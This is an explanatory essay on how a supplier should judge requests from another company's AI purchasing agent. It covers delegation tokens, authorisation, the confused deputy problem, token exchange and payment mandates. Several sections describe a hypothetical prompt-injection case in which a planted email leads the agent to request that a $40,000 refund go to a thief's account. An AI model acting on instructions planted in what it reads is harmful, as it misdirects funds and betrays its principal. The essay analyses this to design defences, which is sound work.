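# Trusting another organisation's AI agent: why identity is not enough and what the judgement must weigh

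## When one organisation's agent asks another to act

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to plan and take actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies mostly began by using agents inside their own systems to write code, search documents and answer customers' questions. Some agents now also deal with other companies, which then have to decide whether to do what the agents ask.

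A manufacturer's purchasing agent might make three requests of a company that supplies it with metal parts. The agent asks to see the current price list, orders custom parts worth $40,000, and asks the supplier to change the bank account for a $40,000 refund that the supplier owes on an earlier batch. Each request puts the supplier at risk. Its prices could reach a competitor, it could be left with custom parts that no other customer wants, or it could send the refund to a thief and still owe the buyer the money.

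In this exchange the supplier is the relying party, the organisation that must decide whether to act on an agent's request. A trust judgement is its decision about whether to rely on the agent for one action, and on what conditions. The supplier judges each request separately, so it might sensibly give the agent the price list but refuse the bank change.

### The path of one request

The order for custom parts is the easiest of the three to follow from start to finish. It begins when an employee in the buyer's purchasing department types an instruction to the buyer's agent: "Reorder the brackets for the spring build from the usual supplier, spend no more than $45,000, and ask me first if delivery will take longer than six weeks." The buyer is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The supplier doesn't see the instruction, so it doesn't know about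 the spending cap or that the employee wants to be consulted if delivery will take more than six weeks.

Then the agent plans. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The loop might run a dozen times for the brackets. The agent looks up the stock level, opens the last purchase order, reads two emails from the engineers about a revised drawing, and settles on 800 pieces. All of that happens on the buyer's side, so if the agent picked up the wrong drawing, the supplier will notice only if the order looks odd.

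To place the order, the agent needs to show evidence of its delegation, the limited authority the buyer has granted it to act on the buyer's behalf. The usual evidence is a token, a short signed data record that the buyer's identity system issues and the agent attaches to its request. A token is one kind of credential, a signed statement about an agent (who runs it, say, or what it may do) that another party can verify. How much the supplier learns from the token depends on what the buyer put in it. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, say a delegation should identify its issuer, the agent, the intended recipient, the task, the permitted action and resource, any constraints, the period it covers, and the conditions for withdrawing it.

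Actual messages can contain much less. The data company Eon moved three of its own agents onto the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A, an open standard that Google released in 2025 for messages between agents). Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. She would still choose A2A again.

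The supplier first authenticates the request, which means checking that it comes from the party it names. It does this by testing the signature against a key it already knows to be the buyer's. Authorisation is the decision about what an authenticated party may do, and both companies make one. The buyer has decided that this agent may order parts up to some limit, and the supplier decides, under its own rules, whether this customer may order custom work on credit.

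The supplier should also check whether the token is still valid. Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or authority before it expires. Suppose an order arrives at 10:04 and the buyer's security team revokes the token at 10:05, or the buyer's status service is down when the supplier checks. The supplier then has to honour, hold, reverse or challenge the order. Li and Xia do not think any one response is right in every case. They want the parties to write down beforehand how a revocation affects requests already under way.

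The last stage is the effect, when the supplier's order system books machine time and somebody cuts the metal. The buyer is now the one who lacks information, with little more than a confirmation number. It also cannot undo the order alone. Reid and colleagues point out that once a commitment has crossed between organisations, any remedy depends on cooperation, contract or the courts, all of which move at human speed.

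The supplier has only a valid signature and an order to go on. Li and Xia describe a provider in the same position when an agent renews a cloud service. The provider can observe an authenticated request and its effect on the provider's own system, but not the employee's instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether something the agent read along the way changed the task. The supplier could ask for the agent's log, but the buyer controls that log, so it would not independently confirm the buyer's account.

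### One company or two

If the agent orders the same brackets from the buyer's own machine shop instead, most of the difficulty goes away. A shop manager who doubts the order can have somebody look up the employee's instruction, read the log, tighten the rules for every purchasing agent, or quickly switch this one off. This is possible because the agent and the shop belong to one trust domain, which is the set of systems, keys, policies and records that one authority controls and can change alone.

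The "can change alone" part of the definition matters more than the company name. Under Li and Xia's version, a subsidiary that runs its own keys and policies can be a separate trust domain from its parent. But a call over the internet to a rented server need not cross a boundary if one authority controls the keys, rules and records at both ends.

For the same reason, some impressive demonstrations are less relevant to the supplier's problem than they seem. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents for 69 employees haggled with one another and closed 186 deals, for more than 500 real items and over $4,000 in all, with no human stepping in during the negotiations. The project is decent evidence that agents can bargain, but because everybody worked for Anthropic and the marketplace was internal, it provides hardly any evidence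 about whether one company should honour a deal with another company's agent.

Products for managing agents' identities rely on the same convenience. DataRobot's *Govern natively, federate outward, and what breaks across trust domains*, a blog post from a company that sells AI software, explains that they work because one platform issues the identity, governs it and can monitor every step. It adds that the identity token "may mean nothing" outside that platform's reach.

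Two organisations can use the same word to mean different things. TechRadar's *Why AI agents misread data across company boundaries*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software firm Exalate, gives the example of two companies whose ticket systems both have a "Priority" field but define it differently. Someone inside one company can settle what the field means there, but nobody can settle it for both companies unless they agree. In the order for brackets, "delivery date" could mean the day the parts leave the supplier or the day they reach the buyer, and neither side's software would raise an error.

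### What differs from an ordinary program

Companies have used Electronic Data Interchange, a standard format for exchanging business documents, to send each other orders for more than 40 years, according to Deloitte's *Agentic commerce*. A typical program sends a purchase order when stock falls below a number that a person has set. Programmers specified every kind of message it can send, so the supplier can test the connection once and expect the program to behave much the same way next month.

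Nobody writes down an agent's steps in advance, so the same instruction might lead to one order on Tuesday, and to two smaller orders and a question about lead times on Wednesday. What the agent reads can also change what it does next. This is useful, because an agent that reads the engineers' emails can pick up the revised drawing without anyone reprogramming it, but it is also dangerous.

Suppose that one of the emails the agent opens while looking for the drawing contains a line, written by an attacker, saying that supplier refunds now go to a new account. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. The agent asks the supplier to change the refund account and attaches its token. If the buyer made the token's permissions broad enough to cover account details, the request passes every check. The employee may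 never find out the email existed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that untrusted content can give an agent instructions its user never sees.

Li and Xia cite several studies of such attacks but warn that these show how an agent can go wrong and do not measure how often it happens in real deployments. An agent can also produce the same request without an attacker, by misreading an honest email.

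### How common such requests are

In late 2026, agents that openly offer to deal with other companies' agents are rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) provides the best count. It checked 36.1 million internet domains for A2A "agent cards", the files in which an organisation advertises an agent and what it can do, and found 310 valid cards at the standard address, or roughly one for every 116,000 domains. The count misses agents that companies connect privately to known partners, as a manufacturer and its regular supplier would probably do. It also doesn't show whether anyone uses the advertised agents.

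Announcements are more positive. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard and that it is in production use in several industries. Supporting a standard takes little effort, though, and the announcement comes from the body that hosts the project.

Surveys of people who build agents should reveal the private links that a scan cannot find. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked who mainly uses these systems and got answers for 67 deployed ones. The main users were employees of the same organisation for 52% of the systems, outside customers for 40%, and other software for about 8%. That last group includes a company's own internal services, so the share serving another company's agents must be smaller. The sample is small and leans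 towards the researchers' professional networks, and the data, from April to November 2025, are old for this field. But Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and startups in mid-2026, still found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately, even within a single organisation.

It is far more common for only one side of a deal to use an agent. In Deloitte's research, which draws on surveys of more than 1,000 US buyers and suppliers, nearly 40% of business buyers already used agentic AI in purchasing, for tasks such as comparing products, configuring orders and reviewing contracts, and 24% of suppliers used agents in sales. Deloitte, a consultancy with an interest in promoting the trend, still treats direct transactions between different companies' agents as an end state some way off. The live cases that Reid and colleagues found are consistent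 with this. Pactum's agents negotiate within set limits with Walmart's suppliers, who are represented by people. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for companies including DHL, mostly with people. So the relying party in 2026 is usually a person or an ordinary order system dealing with somebody else's agent.

### New problem or old one

Some people in the industry think the numbers are low because trust is missing. DataRobot calls the case of an agent acting in a domain its owner does not control "genuinely unsolved", and says anyone who claims otherwise is selling inside a single trust domain. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) says agents that complete purchases are not practical yet, not least because people do not trust them with payments or binding prices. It proposes letting agents search and talk while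 fixed code handles the bids and the money. Both posts come from companies with something to sell, and neither includes any measurements.

The opposite view is that trusting another organisation's agent is ordinary business trust with new software. Suppliers have always taken orders from purchasing clerks without knowing what the clerks' managers told them. Clerks, like agents, can be deceived, for example by fake emails about bank accounts. Suppliers rely on a contract, a credit limit and the expectation that the buyer will take responsibility for its clerk's mistakes.

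Reid and colleagues accept a fair amount of this. They argue that narrow permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and due diligence on counterparties all carry over, and that organisations need only extend them to agents. They also list ways in which agents differ from people. A failure can spread faster than a person can step in. Many copies of one agent share the same flaw, so an email that fools a purchasing agent at one customer may fool the same product at fifty others. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, although it is still possible to deter the company behind it.

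There is little evidence for the stronger claim, that trust between organisations is *the* obstacle to deployment. Companies are wary of agents even on their own systems, and a firm that will not let an agent act there must resolve that well before it matters whether a supplier would believe the agent. In a November 2026 survey of large US firms by PYMNTS, 89% used agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. Just over half of the executives said that internal barriers held AI back more than technology did. Deloitte found that 42% of organisations were still working out a strategy for agents and another 35% had none. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a McKinsey survey of May and June 2026 found just 12% of respondents scaling agents in IT, the function where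 they had spread furthest.

The supplier's problem is still real, but it seems worth considering requests one at a time, because the two camps often appear to have different ones in mind. A customer login has been good enough for a price list for years. If asked to change a bank account, a careful supplier would not take a clerk's word either, and would ring a number it already had on file. The $40,000 order is harder to classify, and the answer depends largely on how much the supplier may conclude from the buyer's signature, the only thing it can check for itself.

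## What a verified identity proves and what it leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone who could use the buyer's key signed the request, and that nobody has altered it since. This rules out an ordinary impostor writing to the supplier under the buyer's name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports on a closed workshop of lawyers, technologists and former officials. They disagreed about how fast agents were changing things, but agreed that it is still very hard to tell who is behind an action, whom they are acting for and what they intend. Real signature checks can fail, but even a perfect one would establish only who is acting and perhaps for whom, not what they intend.

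### Trusting someone to do something

The political theorist Russell Hardin treated trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. People often leave out the X, but someone who says "I trust my accountant" would probably not let the accountant fix their car's brakes. Here A is the supplier, and authentication establishes who B is. X is different in each of the agent's three requests.

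To share the price list, the supplier has to trust the buyer to keep the prices confidential. To accept the order, it has to trust that the buyer wants these particular parts and will pay for them. To issue the refund, it has to trust the buyer's agent to give details of an account that belongs to the buyer. All three requests carry the same signature, so the signature gives no reason to treat them differently. A confidentiality agreement and ten years of business without incident may be enough to justify sharing the price list, but they have no bearing on whether someone tampered with what the agent read this morning.

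Diego Gambetta, a sociologist, proposed a definition in 1988 that makes trust a matter of degree. He took it to be the subjective probability that A assigns to B's performing a particular action, at a time when A cannot yet monitor the action and has to make a choice that depends on it. That fits the supplier well, because it must cut the metal before it finds out whether the buyer will accept the parts. The definition also helps to show what authentication contributes. Call a request sound if the buyer wants it and means to stand by it. Forged requests are almost never sound, so

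P(sound) ≈ P(genuine) × P(sound | genuine).

Authentication pushes P(genuine) towards 1 but doesn't change the other factor, the probability that a genuine request is sound. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the requests to change bank details that a supplier receives by email really come from the customer, and that 98% of those are sound. Without authentication, the supplier should be about 88% confident in such a request. With perfect authentication it should be 98% confident, and better cryptography cannot remove the remaining 2% of doubt.

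The second factor also depends on X. A thief gains little by tricking an agent into asking for a price list, but gains $40,000 by tricking it into asking for a refund to be sent to a different bank account. Thieves will therefore aim for requests like the refund, so a genuine request to change bank details is more likely to be unsound than a genuine request for prices.

Identity helps indirectly. Once the supplier knows who the buyer is, it can look up six years of orders and see that 800 brackets is about normal, or find the contract that governs disputes. But those facts come from the supplier's own files, and a new customer with an equally good signature would have no such history.

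It is also less obvious who B is when B is an agent rather than a clerk. A token might name the company, the agent product, or one running copy of it. The supplier could reasonably trust the company to pay its invoices without knowing whether the company's software can read an engineering drawing.

### How computer security separated the two

Computer security researchers have studied this distinction for more than thirty years. *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, a 1992 paper by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, bases its theory of authentication on a relation called "speaks for". If one party speaks for another, anything the first states counts as a statement by the second. The parties can be people, communication channels or keys. Here, the supplier reasons that the key speaks for the buyer and signed the request, so the buyer is asking for the new account. The supplier then checks whether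 the buyer is allowed to have one.

The theory allows compound parties that express a role or a delegated authority, so a cautious supplier can treat "the agent acting for the buyer" as distinct from the buyer and give it fewer rights. But "speaks for" attributes a statement regardless of how the statement came about. If a malicious email fooled the agent, and the supplier accepts that the agent speaks for the buyer on account details, it follows that the buyer asked for its money to go to a thief. The logic is working correctly here, because it is meant to determine whose statement this is.

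Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, criticised the security systems of the day for using certificates, signed records that link a key to a name, to establish who held a key without answering the question an application needed answered: "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" They described how an application fetched the certificates, verified the signatures, checked for revocations, and looked for a chain leading back to an authority it already trusted. The application then extracted a name, looked up what that person was allowed to do, and compared the request with local policy. Certificates did not help it get from the name to the permitted action, although a mistake there could be as dangerous as a mistake about the name.

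Their alternative, a system called PolicyMaker, attached permissions to keys directly. In one of their examples, which resembles the bracket order, a company authorises a key to sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns. The authorisation leaves out the approver's name and rank because they are only incidental to whether the supplier should accept the order. PolicyMaker could also respond to a request with extra conditions that would make it acceptable, whereas a simpler system could only approve or reject it. Blaze (1996), in *"trust management" vs. "certified identity"*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, described a shift from certifying whom a key belongs to towards certifying what it may do.

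Identity is sometimes unnecessary as well as insufficient. Blaze and colleagues gave the example of an electronic voting system that must check that someone is a registered voter without learning who they are. They also warned that trusting someone does not automatically mean trusting whoever they trust. In PGP, an email encryption program whose users vouch for one another's keys, Alice may fully trust Bob to vouch for keys, and Bob may fully trust Carol, but it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Carol. Similarly, if a supplier trusts a buyer and the buyer trusts its agent, it doesn't follow that the supplier should trust the agent.

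By 2000, companies were selling certificates as a general answer to network security. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) objected first to the loose use of the word "trust", asking "Who do we trust, and for what?" (PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the system that issues and checks certificates.) When cryptographers called a certificate authority trusted, they meant only that it looked after its own keys properly. That did not mean anyone should rely on its certificates for a tiny payment, let alone a million-dollar purchase order. Ellison and Schneier also thought every step of the sales argument for certificates was faulty: that a certificate gives you a name, that the name tells you who the person is, and that this is all you need to know. You may know only one John Robinson, for instance, but the certificate authority knows many, so you still have to work out whether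 the certificate belongs to yours.

In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. In its press release, ITU (2026) distinguishes identity systems, which establish who is acting, from trustworthiness, which determines whether that actor is reliable. In the group's terms of reference, ITU calls identity alone "insufficient" and says the core question is "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act". It adds that no single authority can establish or enforce trust across organisational boundaries.

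The wording in the terms of reference is better, because defining trustworthiness as just the reliability of an actor leaves out the X again. An agent that has reordered brackets for a year without a mistake may be rated highly for reliability, but the supplier would still have little reason to trust what it says about a bank account. How the group will handle this is unclear, and so far ITU has contributed only a statement of the problem. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that the group will first meet in person on 30 November and 1 December 2026 and cannot issue binding standards. The group passes its reports to ITU's security experts or to other standards bodies.

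### The confused deputy

The best-known example of a program misusing real authority comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy recalled it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after it happened. One of Tymshare's programs was a compiler, which turns a user's code into something the computer can run. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them to a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

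Users could tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. One user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing information.

The operating system correctly identified the program making the request, and the program had the permission it used. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a reference to an output file, and a user without access to the billing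 file would have had no reference to it to give.

The buyer's agent can be a deputy of the same kind. It has the buyer's authority to deal with suppliers and reads emails that almost anyone can send. The thief has no authority over the refund, so he supplies an account number and relies on the agent's authority. Semgrep, a software security company, predicts in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that the spread of agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy. The prediction appears on a vendor's blog, so it warrants some caution, but it is easy to check how the remedy would work on the refund.

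If the buyer gives the agent only a capability to place one order, the planted email fails because the agent has no means of changing an account. But if the agent's duties include keeping the buyer's account details up to date, it needs a capability to change them, and the thief only has to influence which number it enters. The thief is then steering the agent within an action that the buyer meant to allow, whereas the user at Tymshare steered the compiler to a file he had no right to touch.

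In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they describe as the first formal account of what makes a program free of such attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted input not influence results that should depend only on trusted input. A compiler's programmer can try to enforce this by handling the user's input separately. It is much harder in an agent, because the language model takes in both the employee's instruction and the stranger's email as text, and reading emails is part of the job. In any case, the trusted and untrusted inputs mix on the buyer's side, where the supplier can't see it.

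### Six questions about one refund

Li and Xia break the supplier's uncertainty into six questions and insist that answering one does not answer the next. Their work is conceptual and they did not test it on real systems, but the distinctions can be checked against the earlier refund request, in a version where a planted email prompted the request and the token is broad enough to cover account details.

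A request is authentic if it can be attributed to the party it names. The signature matches the buyer's key, so this request is authentic, provided that nobody has stolen the key.

The request has integrity because nobody has changed it since it was issued. The thief's account number was already in the request when the agent signed it, so the signature protects that number from tampering just as it would protect a legitimate one.

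The next test, which Li and Xia call semantic conformance, is whether the fields, types and units follow a format both sides have agreed on. The account number has the right number of digits and the reference matches a refund the supplier owes, so the request passes, but this doesn't show that the buyer has changed banks.

Up to this point the supplier's software can do all the checking, and a crooked request looks exactly like an honest one. Policy acceptability is different because it depends on a rule that the supplier chooses. Li and Xia define it as whether the party checking the request accepts it under a named policy, for a particular audience, time and context. The same crooked request passes if the supplier lets any customer with a suitable token change its details, but stops here if the supplier requires somebody to telephone the customer before any bank change.

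Evidentiary sufficiency means that the record supports a particular decision with as much assurance as that decision requires. Gaps in the record matter too. Everything the supplier has seen came through the agent, and the supplier has heard nothing from the buyer's finance department or bank. That might be enough to justify opening a query, but it is weak support for sending $40,000.

Asking the agent for more signed documents would not help much. Li and Xia warn of "evidence laundering", in which a compromised system puts a valid signature on a false account to make it seem credible. The system could also leave out an inconvenient record or give different accounts to different parties. They want a relying party to have a basis for trust beyond the sender's signature, in proportion to what is at stake. This could be evidence from an independent source, a way of challenging the claim that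 preserves conflicting records, or an assessment by a qualified outsider that includes its limits. The call to a number already on file is an easy approximation. It reaches the same company, but by a route that the thief probably doesn't control.

Legal effect is the consequence that law, a contract or a recognised tribunal attaches to all this. Cryptography can't determine whether a supplier that pays the thief still owes the buyer $40,000, and similar questions have been settled in opposite ways under different rules. Ellison and Schneier observed that under some American digital signature laws of their time, such as those of Utah and Washington, the owner of a key with an approved certificate was responsible for whatever was signed with it, even if a virus did the signing. Under the rules for credit card orders by post or telephone, if a customer denied a purchase, the merchant had to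 prove it. A supplier should find out which kind of rule applies to it before an agent asks it to move money.

### What can be wrong behind a valid signature

The planted email is only one way a genuine request can go wrong. The table lists five, along with where to look for evidence of each.

| What is wrong | How it could happen with the buyer's agent | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
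| The authority does not cover the action | The token allows orders only, and the agent asks for a bank change | In the token, which the supplier can read |
| The agent misread its task | It orders 800 brackets to a drawing that the engineers have replaced | In the employee's instruction and the engineers' emails |
| Someone redirected the agent | A line in an email supplies a thief's account number | In the buyer's mailbox and logs |
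| The model or its prompt changed | The buyer's software vendor switches language models overnight, and the agent starts rounding quantities up | In the vendor's records, and perhaps the buyer's |
| The principal acts in bad faith | The buyer orders parts that it knows it cannot pay for | Possibly nowhere in writing |

Of these, the credential can reveal only a request that exceeds the agent's authority, and even that depends on how narrowly the buyer defined the authority. The buyer holds the evidence of misreadings and redirections, but may not look for it until an invoice arrives. A supplier that knows the customer well might notice an odd quantity or an outdated drawing number, but it would be relying on its own experience rather than the credential.

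A buyer can change the model behind its purchasing agent without changing the agent's name or key. A supplier usually learns of a new clerk from the name at the bottom of the emails, but it may see no sign of a new model. The good record it has built up for "the buyer's purchasing agent" then describes a model the agent no longer uses.

Bad faith differs from the rest in that the agent may be working perfectly, following the instructions of a buyer that doesn't intend to pay. The buyer could also act in bad faith after the order, for example by claiming that its agent exceeded its instructions when the price of steel falls the following week. The supplier can prove that the order came with a valid token, but it can't see the agent's instructions, and the buyer keeps the log.

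### Does authorisation settle the matter?

A security engineer could fairly object that nobody who understands the subject expected identity to settle trust, because that is the job of authorisation. *Understanding Authentication and Access Control in Distributed Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Reiter, defines authorisation as determining whether the requester "is trusted to access an object". On this view, the refund goes astray because two companies wrote bad rules, and correcting those rules would solve the problem. The buyer gave a purchasing agent power over bank details, and the supplier relied on a token to determine where to send money.

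This is largely right for the refund. A token that covers only orders would stop the request immediately. If the buyer changes banks, which happens rarely, it can have a named employee approve the exact account number with a separate key, much like the countersigned purchase orders of 1996. The agent then has no decision to make, so an attacker would gain nothing by misleading it. A dishonest employee could still cause trouble, as was already the case before agents.

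The order for brackets is harder. The agent may spend up to $45,000 with the usual supplier, and it orders $40,000 worth of brackets made to the wrong drawing. It had permission to place the order, but the buyer doesn't want the parts. The buyer could have put the drawing number, quantity and delivery date in the token, but an employee who has worked all of that out has done most of the agent's job. An agent is useful because it can settle details that its principal did not specify, and as long as it has that freedom, it can use its permission in ways the principal would have refused.

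Li and Xia's framework separates recognising an agent from confirming its authority for a task, and from judging whether an action stays within the task's purpose. They concede that a signature made by the agent's own system cannot establish what the user intended.

Widening the meaning of authorisation to include purpose, evidence and the buyer's honesty would make the objection true by definition, but it wouldn't help the supplier, which would still have to decide what its authorisation rule should take into account. Reiter's definition, which includes the word "trusted", comes close to suggesting this wider meaning. The buyer's authorisation isn't enough by itself, because a dishonest buyer has fully authorised its agent, and only a rule of the supplier's own, such as a credit limit, offers any protection.

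The objection also assumes that relying parties can check authority for a particular action, and many can't. According to Biometric Update, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing infrastructure supports the checks that a government service must make before it lets an agent act. She called it strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and weak at proving that somebody may represent a company. The means to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". These are one official's ratings, and they concern public services. A manufacturer and its supplier can agree between themselves on what a token must contain, without waiting for a government to build anything.

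## The case for identity and delegated authority

The strongest argument from people who build identity systems is that the supplier's decision is hard mainly because buyers give agents too much authority for too long, often under somebody else's name. They argue that if each agent has its own identity, receives only enough authority for one task and loses that authority soon afterwards, most harmful requests will fail before anyone has to decide whether to trust the agent.

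Identity comes first because the other controls depend on it. If an employee lets the agent log in with her password, the supplier's records show that she placed the order herself, and the buyer can't block the agent without blocking her too. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency, reports that this kind of sharing has quickly become common. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions care about this because organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility after a failure, which requires records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

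Narrow authority makes a genuine request more likely to be sound as well, because an agent can no longer get a valid token for many unsound requests.

Much of the industry agrees. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the organisations that asked for verifiable credentials, limited authority and revocation at machine speed. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, asked for the same in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), filed by its threat-modelling group. Several of these organisations sell or maintain identity technology, so their agreement is not surprising.

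### Three credentials instead of one

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with existing standards. It builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets people give an app access to, for example, their calendar without sharing their password, and OpenID Connect, which adds login to OAuth. Both rely on a provider that issues and checks tokens. For the bracket order, the provider would be the buyer's identity system.

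The employee logs in, and the identity system issues a user token with information about her. She then registers the agent, or the software does so automatically when it creates the agent. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and cannot do. Finally, she signs a delegation token that authorises this agent to do particular tasks for her.

The delegation token contains a reference to both the user token and the agent token, such as a cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody can reuse the employee's permission for a different agent. It also has an expiry time, or an address where others can check whether she has withdrawn it. The supplier verifies her signature, confirms that the user and agent tokens are valid, and reads the limits. Because the three tokens are separate, the buyer can cancel one task without disabling the agent, or replace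 the agent without changing the employee's account.

The supplier also learns things from an agent's credential that it could not learn from a password, such as the agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities and gives it every record, including a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and nobody notices the caveat about this at the end. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

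### A delegation for the brackets

The employee allowed the agent to spend up to $45,000. The supplier doesn't need to know this, and if it did, it might raise its price to just under that limit. So it would be better for the agent to get a quote first, then ask the buyer's identity system for a delegation that covers only that quote. The sample delegation below uses the fields that Li and Xia recommend, plus one for passing authority on.

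| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The buyer's identity system, under a delegation the employee signed that morning |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, running copy 17, with its own key |
| Recipient | The supplier's ordering system only |
| Task | Spring bracket reorder, quote 3318 |
| Permitted action | Place one order |
| Limits | 800 brackets to drawing revision D; total no more than $40,000; delivery to the main plant within six weeks |
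| Valid | 3 March, 10:00 to 10:15 |
| Passing on | Not allowed |
| Withdrawal | The supplier checks the buyer's status service just before accepting; an order it accepted before a withdrawal stands |

The delegation forbids anything it does not list, including the refund request, a second order, an order for $60,000 and any use of the token at 10:20.

The buyer's identity system might even catch a request for the wrong drawing. Before issuing the delegation, it could look up the current revision in the engineers' register and refuse a request for an old one. The supplier can't make that check, but it wouldn't have to. The lookup is essential, because if the identity system only copies in the revision the agent supplies, the delegation will carry a valid signature even when that revision is wrong.

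The fifteen-minute window also limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. NIST warns that developers often give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them, and leave copies in configuration files and logs. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes the sender prove that it holds a matching private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

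### From one identity system to the other

The supplier's ordering system probably won't accept a token directly from the buyer's identity system, and there are good reasons for it not to. The supplier has its own rules about customers and credit, and it would rather not teach every internal program to read every customer's tokens. Token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised for OAuth in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that suits a different recipient. Between two companies it could work like this:

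1. The agent presents its internal token to the buyer's identity system and asks for one addressed to the supplier.
2. The buyer's system checks its own rules, then signs a statement with the limits in the table.
3. The agent takes the statement to the supplier's authorisation server, which verifies the signature against a key the two companies exchanged when they set up the account.
4. The supplier's server applies its own rules, such as the buyer's credit limit, and issues a token that works only in its ordering system.
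5. The agent uses that token to place the order.

Each company keeps control of its own decision. The supplier can give the agent less than the buyer asked for, and neither company has to open its internal systems to the other. But they have to agree in advance on keys and on the meaning of fields such as the delivery date, which is reasonable for a regular customer but a lot of work for someone buying a single bracket.

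### Passing authority on and taking it back

Agents sometimes hand part of a job to other agents. The buyer's purchasing agent might ask a second agent to compare freight prices, and the second might call a third that belongs to a carrier. Authority should only ever shrink along such a chain. If the employee's own authority is A₀, and each grant permits a set of actions G, then after n grants the last agent may do

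Aₙ = A₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ.

A delegated agent can take only the actions that every grant allows. If the purchasing agent gives the freight agent permission only to read delivery addresses, a malicious web page that completely fools the freight agent still can't get it to order anything.

Token exchange does not guarantee that authority shrinks with each new token. The server that issues the token decides how much authority to put in it, and a badly configured server could put in too much. Macaroons, a token design that Google researchers published in 2014, enforce the limit cryptographically. A holder can add restrictions but can't remove them, because each one is used to calculate the signature. The supplier could issue the buyer a broad macaroon, and the buyer could add "orders only" and "up to $40,000" before giving it to the agent, without contacting the supplier again.

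It is also hard to keep track of who did what. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* points out that existing methods can support one party acting for another, but that the links between identity, responsibility and limits can be lost when agent A delegates to B and B calls C. The token exchange standard lets a token list earlier agents in the chain, but only for information, and the recipient must base access decisions on the current agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* similarly claims only that today's frameworks handle simple agent scenarios.

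When the employee revokes her delegation, every token derived from it should stop working. Each recipient can check with the issuer before acting, but this is slow and fails if the issuer's service is down. Alternatively, tokens can expire quickly, which requires no message but lets a revoked token work until it expires. If each token lasts ten minutes and every exchange starts a new ten minutes, revoked authority could last nearly half an hour across three exchanges. An issuer can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it came from.

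A gap of a few minutes is probably fine for a price list, but the supplier should check just before it accepts the $40,000 order, as the sample delegation requires.

### Signed purchases

Narrow delegation is most developed in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses a signed record called a mandate. If the customer is present, the merchant signs a cart listing the exact items and price, and the customer signs it too. If the customer will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as which merchants the agent may use and when the permission expires. The agent can then buy when it finds a suitable offer.

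A signed cart leaves the agent almost no discretion. An intent mandate leaves the agent much more, and in the 2025 version the mandate included a description in ordinary language of what the customer wanted. Someone still has to decide whether the purchase fits that description. If it doesn't, who pays depends on contracts and payment rules, not on the signature.

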